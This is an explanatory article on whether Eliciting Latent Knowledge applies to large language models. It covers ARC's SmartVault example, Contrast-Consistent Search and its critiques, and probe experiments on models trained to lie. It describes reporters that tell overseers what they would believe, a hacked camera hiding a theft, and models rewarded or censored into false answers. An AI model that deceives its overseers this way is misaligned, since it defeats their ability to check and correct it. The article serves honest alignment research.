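# Does Eliciting Latent Knowledge apply to large language models?

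## What did ARC's problem ask for, and does it cover language models?

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Paul Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed it in December 2021. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's running example was a model that predicts camera footage. Much of the later work under the name ELK concerns large language models, and researchers disagree about whether they pose the same problem as ARC's example. The dispute mixes three questions: whether the problem arises for language models at all, whether these models represent truth in a form that someone can read out, and whether any method finds the model's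 own view instead of somebody else's.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes ELK as a search for patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of the world, especially where nobody can easily verify the answer or trust the model's output. That description leans towards methods that use activations, such as probes, whereas ARC asked for a way of training and left open what the method examines.

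### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond using sensors and actuators. Its owners do not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries the actions out. Humans watch predicted videos and say which ones look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

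A video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because a thief may have left a fake on the pedestal or put a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. The search scores only the video, so it does not rule out plans that end this way. More cameras would help for a while, but elaborate enough plans might defeat those too. However, the predictor could hardly have forecast the video correctly without somehow representing the fake or the screen, so ARC would rather find out from the predictor whether the video can be trusted.

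Developers question the predictor by attaching a reporter, a second output (or "head") that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in words. They train the reporter on easy cases, such as footage from a vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when humans can't understand the plans.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. To simplify the example, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator runs only the actions and the predicted video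 through a copy of the human's reasoning and gives whatever answer the human would reach.

Wherever humans judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and a hacked camera hides the theft. The human simulator answers that the diamond is on the pedestal in both worlds, while the direct translator gives that answer only when it is true. Humans cannot label the second world correctly, so they cannot use it to teach a reporter the difference. Training on mistaken labels favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes, and penalises the direct translator for correct answers.

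### Whether the problem needs two separate parts

ELK can apply to a language model even though the model is one undivided network. The drawings in Christiano and colleagues encourage a common reading that ELK assumes a model with a separable predictor and reporter, but the reporter is something developers add to the model. The drawings also split the predictor into two stages, one that works out what is going on and one that renders the video, but footnote 8 says that the model need not have such parts. According to footnote 65, a generative model is merely the cleanest case, and the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to any system that has been trained by gradient descent (the usual procedure of adjusting a network's parameters bit by bit to lower its loss) and has acquired some knowledge that helps it get a low loss.

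The appendix states the problem more exactly, without the vault example. It assumes an arbitrary architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function ℒ(M_θ), and an optimiser that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. A solution supplies a modified architecture M⁺, which does everything M did and can also answer a question Q in natural language, along with a training procedure that takes a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ must run about as fast as the original and do about as well at the original task when it isn't asked a question. Above all, it must not give an answer A when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better. If ℒ is the loss for next-word prediction, this setup describes a language model. The reporter could then be a probe on the activations, or the language model itself after further training on questions and answers.

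ARC also had language models in mind. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch between human and machine concepts, one that can't be described simply as a difference between higher-level and lower-level abstractions, and they use large language models to illustrate it. They say that people looking inside such a model recognise some of its structures and computations but fail to recognise quite a lot of others. They think these models may reason mostly in human concepts, but that part of the reasoning may instead be alien, have no short explanation, and become harder to follow as models pass human ability. In that case, people would still get predictions from the model, but it would be less and less clear whether its words state its own beliefs or predict what a human would say. The passage shows that ARC meant the problem to cover language models, but it is weak evidence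 about actual models because it describes two possibilities and reports no experiment on either.

### When a language model counts as knowing something

Whether the problem covers language models then depends on the meaning of "knowledge", which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They list informal criteria that together would make a case of knowledge indisputable, but admit they cannot test these criteria for an arbitrary model.

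For example, suppose a language model learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at forecasting next year's news. A bank has declared reserves that it does not hold. This month's articles describe the bank as healthy, next year's will describe its collapse, and the model predicts both well. Someone asks the model whether the bank holds the reserves it has declared.

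The question concerns a fact about the world, and its two possible answers are very different. Missing reserves have effects that people broadly understand, such as refused withdrawals. The model can predict what people would say about banks and reserves, including in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly about banks whose position humans can work out. The state of the reserves also matters for the model's training task, because next year's articles would read quite differently if the money were there. So far the bank case is much like the diamond case, and an outsider could check most of this without examining the model's internals.

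The other criteria concern the model's internal computation. Some feature of it must robustly track the reserves, and that tracking must be what lowers the model's loss. The same feature must also explain why, on this particular input, the model's predictions fit the actual world better than they would fit a world where the reserves existed. A language model could forecast the collapse and still fail these criteria. Perhaps it has only learned that banks which get a certain kind of glowing coverage tend to be in trouble a year later. It would then have a feature for the tone of the coverage and maybe none for the reserves. ARC does not treat any single criterion as necessary, so this failure would not settle whether the model knows the reserves are missing.

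A language model gains nothing at its training task by tracking facts that don't affect text, so the problem doesn't arise for those facts. It arises only for facts that overseers cannot check, that affect the text, and that the model has learned to use in predicting it.

### A predictor that already works in human language

The SmartVault's predictor outputs video, and humans are involved mainly as judges of it. A language model, by contrast, learns from human writing by predicting what a person would say next, so it can already simulate humans before anyone adds a reporter. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* leads up to ELK with an imagined chat in which someone asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most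 common way to investigate what a model has encoded is to ask it in some form. A human simulator would pass that test wherever humans could grade the answers.

ARC discusses this point in an appendix on weight-sharing, where the reporter reuses the predictor's parameters. In the main argument, the human simulator must contain its own description of how humans reason. Christiano and colleagues grant that a real predictor would already have a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably use that model. Christiano had this example in mind when he first wrote about the issue. They set it aside partly because preventing the reuse would not be enough. A reporter could still model humans by itself, and doing so might still be simpler than translating honestly. They also found that a reporter that models humans by itself is a more general counterexample,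 because it applies in any domain and requires fewer assumptions.

That choice makes sense if the goal is a method that cannot fail, but the case ARC set aside is the ordinary one for language models. One natural idea is to penalise complexity during training, in the hope that a whole model of human reasoning takes more parameters to specify than a translation of a few concepts. ARC's answer for the vault is that the human model has a fixed size, while the translation can keep growing as the predictor grows. The penalty looks even weaker in a language model, because pretraining has already produced the human model and reusing it adds little complexity. Christiano and colleagues warn against letting the reporter learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, as this may push training towards imitation.

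A shared language could help the honest reporter too. If a language model reasons mostly in human concepts, little translation is needed, but only experiments can show how far that holds. Language models also add a complication that the vault example lacks, because ARC mostly assumes that all its human labellers think alike, while text has countless authors. On the simulator view, a language model imitates many of those authors and need not have a standpoint of its own.

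### Worst case and average case

ARC wants a training strategy that works however gradient descent shapes the model's internals. It conducts its research as a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a possible model for which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. If the breaker's counterexample is coherent, the builder must revise the strategy, even if such a model is unlikely. The Bayes nets are examples used in this game, and Christiano and colleagues expect real models to reason in a much messier way. They focus on the worst case because they fear that methods that work for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find replacements.

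In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main types of proposal. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answers for worlds that look identical. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary as required but don't reliably indicate what happened to the diamond.

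An average-case method has to work only on models as they are, and experiments count as evidence that it does. Christiano and colleagues would take this approach themselves if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan that even one of them flagged for tampering. They think this could plausibly work for the more straightforward forms of the problem, but almost certainly not for models large enough to run their own optimisation processes. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

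A probe that recovered the truth from every existing language model would still not solve ARC's worst-case problem. ARC's counterexamples, in turn, don't show how often training turns a real language model into a human simulator.

### What feedback on behaviour can guarantee

Part of ARC's informal argument became a theorem in June 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restated ELK using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of variables that describe an environment, an agent's decisions and its reward. The restatement separates truth from honesty. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the likeliest value by the agent's own lights:

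Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ,

where Pr_A is probability according to the agent's model of the world and o is what the agent observes. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, and under some technical conditions, the honest policies turn out to be exactly the truthful ones. That sounds encouraging, since developers who reward true answers would then be rewarding honest ones.

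But developers can only reward what their evaluator takes to be true. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it acts optimally for its reward however the environment shifts. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", their more general name for the human simulator. Language models meet the condition about predictable mistakes whenever their human raters err in regular ways.

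The main theorem covers an easier case, in which the evaluator is never wrong during training but would be wrong on some inputs outside it. One of the paper's examples is a model that labels code as correct or incorrect. An engineer's labels are all correct during training, but the model is later given code with subtle flaws that the engineer would miss. The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with that of saying what the evaluator will say. The same behaviour is optimal for both goals on the training data, so an agent that always aims to match the evaluator gets the maximum score. A training strategy that does not favour some agents with the maximum score over others may therefore produce it.

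Most of the assumptions make the developers' task easier. The agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so their concepts match, and every question refers unambiguously to one variable. This makes the result stronger for language models, because even if a model thought entirely in human concepts, correct feedback on its answers could not by itself guarantee honesty.

The theorem depends most on the assumption of indifference, which is much less secure. It shows that training may yield the evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is, and the impossibility in the title refers only to a guarantee. Real training is not obviously indifferent, because gradient descent may have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that score equally well. If that bias happens to favour direct translation in language models, training on easy questions might be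 enough, though nobody could prove it from the model's answers.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could take feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, as well as from behaviour. A direct translator and a human simulator that agree on every training question still compute their answers differently, so a method that reads activations might tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues expected telling them apart to be hardest where a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, because a reporter can then easily fake the structure that researchers are looking for.

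## Does Contrast-Consistent Search find what a language model knows?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe on a language model's activations without human labels for which answers are true. Instead, it uses the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year after ARC posed ELK. They share ARC's goal but treat it as an average-case problem.

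### From a contrast pair to an answer

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and attaches both answers to each one. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model processes each text separately, and researchers record its activations φ, usually at the end of the text.

The activations for the two texts should differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. Only truth is of interest, so CCS tries to remove the effect of the final word. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts with their own average, μ⁻:

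φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A linear probe then converts each result into a probability that the text is true, p = σ(θᵀφ̃ + b). Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

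confidence loss = min{p⁺, p⁻}²

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of p⁺ = 0.9 and "No" a probability of p⁻ = 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The probe's final answer is the average of its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

Neither loss would work alone, because a probe that output 0.5 for every input would have no consistency loss, and one that output 0 for every input would have no confidence loss.

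This training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong are equally consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by scoring both on the test set and keeping the more accurate one. The procedure therefore uses a small amount of information from the labels, and no probe can score below 50%. A later reviewer, otherwise favourable to the research, thought this weakened the claim that the method uses no labels.

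The original paper suggests a remedy in an appendix. If two statements fall on opposite sides, the claim that both are true must be false, so whichever side that claim falls on is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised. Labels may also matter because the original training sets all contained equal numbers of each correct answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without that balance. One possible reason is normalisation. If most of the "Yes" texts are true, subtracting their average removes some information about truth as well as the effect of the word "Yes".

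### What the accuracy figures measure

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, classifying topics and completing stories. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is asked directly without worked examples. They calibrated the prompted answers so that each of the two possible answers came up half the time. They also trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels as an upper bound.

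| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's average gain of four points came mostly from T5 and GPT-J, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. CCS was less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

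A method for eliciting knowledge should keep working when the model's output is wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Prompted accuracy fell sharply only in UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from the model imitating false answers. The test is therefore weak evidence that CCS can find what a model knows when its output is wrong.

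Another experiment separated the activations from the output more clearly by using a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The input had no missing words and the label was in the middle, so the output at the end of the text should reveal little about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, while a method that used the output reached 71.6%. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, so CCS was not just learning a quirk of each dataset.

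However, all these scores measure agreement with the correct answers, and Huben objected that this differs from measuring what the model knows. Humans could grade every question, so a probe that worked like ARC's human simulator could have scored just as well.

### Burns's case and Christiano's reply

Burns accepts much of this, and says the experiments do not show that current models have beliefs in any deep sense, or that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a model that is actively lying. Burns suspects that the truth-like feature in current models is roughly "what a human would say is true", and nothing more.

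The case for the method is about future models. A method that uses no human labels may work similarly whether or not humans know the answers, so success on questions people can check is some evidence about questions they can't. Burns expects models to represent truth because it helps them predict text. A writer who has been right so far will probably go on being right, just as a glowing review will probably stay positive. If a prompt lists hard questions with correct answers, a good enough predictor should continue with correct answers, which requires some representation of which answers are correct. Models often represent other useful features, such as sentiment, as directions in activation space, so they may represent truth that way too.

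Burns also expected a model to have few other features that look like truth. A model might usefully represent whether a claim is true and whether a human would believe it, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it would be of little use unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could find one truth-like feature, search for another uncorrelated with it, and repeat until they had found them all. They could then identify the model's own view by using questions that no human can answer. The feature for human belief should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's own view should give confident ones. Burns thought that even a list of about a thousand candidates would be manageable.

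Christiano replied that the absence of labels matters less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, and a probe trained on labels, with a penalty for complexity, should find that direction too. If truth is not represented so simply, CCS has no obvious advantage. The key question is whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use what you know to get a low loss". Christiano gave better than even odds that it is, at least for models somewhat beyond human level, and Burns gave a similar hypothesis a 75–80% chance.

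Christiano was also less impressed by the scores. He thought it unsurprising that CCS matched prompting, because a model's activations are bound to contain something close to what it is about to output, whereas Burns had not expected unlabelled activations to be enough to compete with prompting at all. Christiano also said that CCS closed only about half the gap between prompting and the labelled probe. By the averages in the table, it closed about a quarter of the gap (4 of 16.5 points), or 40% if measured from uncalibrated prompting, which scored 62.8%. But it is unclear what the full gap represents, because labels also teach a probe what the task is.

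### How much the consistency loss contributes

Scott Emmons argued that the performance of CCS comes mostly from the contrast pairs, rather than from the use of logic to identify truth, which had attracted much of the interest in CCS. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method on the same pairs. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Classifying by that direction was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

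Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper from Google, largely confirmed this. They found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They conclude that the consistency condition does little. That may go too far, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards something similar. Let u⁺ and u⁻ be the positions of the two texts along some direction, each averaging zero after normalisation. Emmons, crediting Nora Belrose, wrote the variance of their difference as

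Var(u⁺ − u⁻) = E[(u⁺)²] + E[(u⁻)²] − 2E[u⁺u⁻].

The first two terms are large when texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. So the PCA result shows only that a special loss function adds little, not that consistency is irrelevant. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that can be solved exactly, and got similar performance.

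In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained probes with random directions to see what the probe adds to the activations. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy, helped by the rule that reverses any score below 50%. This makes 50% the wrong baseline for judging CCS. Trained probes still did much better, and Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors.

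Roger also found that the probabilities were often incoherent on new questions. A probe that always answers 0.4 has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.2, and trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test data, confidently rating both answers true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the averaged answer was usually correct, but such probes hardly satisfy the logical consistency that was supposed to identify truth.

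Roger also investigated how many truth-like features a model has. He trained twenty probes in sequence, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly; in UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that finding the model's beliefs among them might be hard.

Burns doubted, in a comment, that the twenty probes detect different things. If every true statement sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone would separate them perfectly, so all the coordinates would carry the same information despite being at right angles. Another of Roger's results gives this reading some support. Removing the single direction between the average true statement and the average false one reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance.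 The twenty probes would be rival truth-like features only if they gave different answers.

### A perfect score for "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other way of sorting questions into two groups. Suppose someone adds "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each movie review in a dataset, after the label "positive" or "negative", using the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. Let h(q) = 1 if the word is "Shed" and 0 if it is "Banana", and consider a probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

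For a "Shed" question, p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. The consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0, the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0, and the averaged answer is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For a "Banana" question, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The losses are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and min{0, 1}² = 0, and the answer is 0. The probe has zero loss even though its answer depends only on which word appears. The same proof works for any h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1.

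The probe has to respond to the combination of word and label, giving 1 to "positive… Shed" and "negative… Banana" and 0 to the other two combinations. If it detected only "Shed", it would give 1 to both texts in a "Shed" pair, and the CCS loss would penalise it heavily for inconsistency. Normalisation removes the average effect of the label but does not necessarily remove the effect of this combination.

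Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers intermediate values. It shows that for any probe and any desired set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}², because the original loss slightly favours low probabilities. Wherever the first probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This changes the answer from 0.85 to 0.15, while the consistency loss and the corrected confidence loss both stay at 0.01.

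The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of training depends on inductive biases, which the prompt, the model and the training procedure can all affect. The proofs refute the argument that CCS must find knowledge because of its loss function, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does so in practice.

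### What the probes learned in practice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated them on T5 and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, PCA and the clustering method k-means, and trained each from 50 random starting points.

Adding "Banana" and "Shed" to movie reviews reduced accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment to chance in Chinchilla. PCA and k-means identified the random word instead. CCS identified the word perfectly in many runs but not in others. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, but the first theorem implies that a low loss doesn't show whether a probe detects the word or the sentiment. The added words affected the instruction-trained T5 less.

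In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention in Chinchilla and T5, but took several in the instruction-trained model. The probes may have found Alice's beliefs or, as the paper suggests, they may only detect whether the label repeats the word she used. Both explanations fit the results equally well. The results count against CCS as a detector of knowledge either way, but the second explanation makes them weaker evidence that models store a separate truth-like feature for each character.

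The next experiment avoided such a simple cue. Alice classified texts by topic and answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She opposed capitalism, so she refused to say "company" and gave a wrong answer instead. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The failure depended on the method and the model. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate throughout.

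The last experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no planted distraction. Chinchilla's accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and improved when the prompt included an instruction to give careful, literal answers, whether or not the answers were attributed to a "Professor Smith". Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true, and an instruction to be careful might cause it to do so. The result still shows that users must choose a prompt without knowing which one brings out the model's knowledge.

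In all these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels worked well, so the activations did contain information about the right answer. However, the unsupervised methods often picked up something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this to CCS's implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once normalisation has removed the "Yes"/"No" difference. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth.

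### Few truth-like features or many

Better normalisation might remove distractions such as "Banana", but it would not remove a feature for somebody else's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns answers that there are few such features, so researchers can list them and choose. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and models can represent a great many features. Huben had made a similar objection, based on how well language models play roles.

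The two sides are partly making different claims. A model may be able to represent thousands of viewpoints, as the critics say, while using only a few on any one question, as Burns says. The Alice experiments don't decide between these claims because the prompt introduced Alice, and Burns had already made an exception for viewpoints introduced in the prompt. But real prompts often mention people and their opinions, so that exception could cover much of ordinary use.

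Burns's test for choosing among the candidates can also fail. Questions that no human can answer would expose a feature for human belief, but the Google DeepMind team note that a capable model could simulate agents that know more than humans. A feature for such an agent's beliefs would also give confident answers to those questions. The team tried to show CCS finding other people's beliefs by using statements that suggested a political stance associated with mistaken views. They got inconsistent probes with low accuracy, though most of the team still thought their hypothesis was very likely right.

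## Can labels from a weaker supervisor draw out what a stronger model knows?

ARC's baseline strategy was to train on questions that people can answer and hope that honesty carries over to harder ones. Two groups have tested this strategy on real language models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, trained probes on easy questions and applied them to harder ones that a model was answering wrongly. OpenAI fine-tuned large models (trained them further on particular tasks) using labels from much smaller models.

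### Alice's answers and Bob's

The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* can work out the right answer but do not always give it. EleutherAI's researchers assembled 12 sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as arithmetic, geography and the sentiment of reviews. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition problems, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. To decide whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, his rule uses longitude instead of latitude.

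The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while some probes on later layers gave Bob's answer.

The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best method, an ordinary labelled probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between two reference scores, which doesn't mean it got 89% of questions right. The lower score comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the upper score comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

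A harder test came closer to ARC's problem. The researchers trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The lower reference was 0.53, the upper one 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

The paper reports 75%, calculated from unrounded scores. CCS recovered 54% on the same test. When the researchers trained CCS on all the prompts, including Bob's, its recovery fell to 15%. A method that needs no labels should benefit from the extra data, so this result removes much of the reason to use one.

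These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but they may make the right answer unusually easy to find. Some of Bob's rules require the model to work out the right answer, since it can't add one to the first digit of the true sum without knowing the sum. The researchers also changed the models only lightly, with a technique that adjusts few parameters. When they fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the best probe's recovery on the hard test fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model, which they left out to save money).

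EleutherAI also tested whether developers who don't know the right answer could detect that a model had stopped answering truthfully. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example lay from that pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detectors did worst on the datasets where the models' behaviour differed least between Alice and Bob, which suggests that they responded at least partly to the change in behaviour and not only to the name in the prompt.

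The quirky models were part of a wider ELK programme at EleutherAI, which released the models and datasets so that others could compare methods on them. Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the paper, also studied the simplest labelled probe, which uses the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. Belrose proved that this direction has a positive inner product with every linear direction that separates true from false, which may explain why such probes carried over well from easy questions to hard ones. By the programme's standard for success, which was lower than ARC's, a probe no more accurate than human judges would still be useful if it made different mistakes from theirs.

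### When honest examples cannot identify truth

The ambiguity in Alice's prompts is a general problem for probes trained only where a model behaves well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls it "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe to find one is the same calculation as training it to find the other. On rival prompts they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

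Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for this behaviour until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally prompts then scored 0.006 for truth at the model's final layer, ranking true and false almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable, and the first probe's failure didn't mean that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It may also be reading a copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit, and that would be little evidence about knowledge that a model has to infer.

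A probe can still work despite the ambiguity. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on ally prompts scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts. In the models where such probes failed at the final layer, they often scored 1.000 at earlier layers, which fits EleutherAI's results. However, good performance on honest examples doesn't show which probe to trust. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on unseen ally prompts but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts.

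Jayabahu's remedy is to include labelled examples in which the model lies. Developers could do this for easy questions, but they would still have to hope the result carried over to hard ones. The labels used to train a probe can contain the same ambiguity as feedback on answers, so reading activations does not by itself avoid the problem that Friedl and colleagues proved for such feedback.

A probe can also outperform a model's answers without any concealment. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" gave an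 AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output ranking's. Researchers who find a gap between a probe and a model's answers therefore need to check the output probabilities before describing the knowledge as hidden.

### Concealment that researchers did not build

In both the quirky models and Jayabahu's game, the experimenters trained the models to give wrong answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies Chinese models that their developers trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that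 they have the information.

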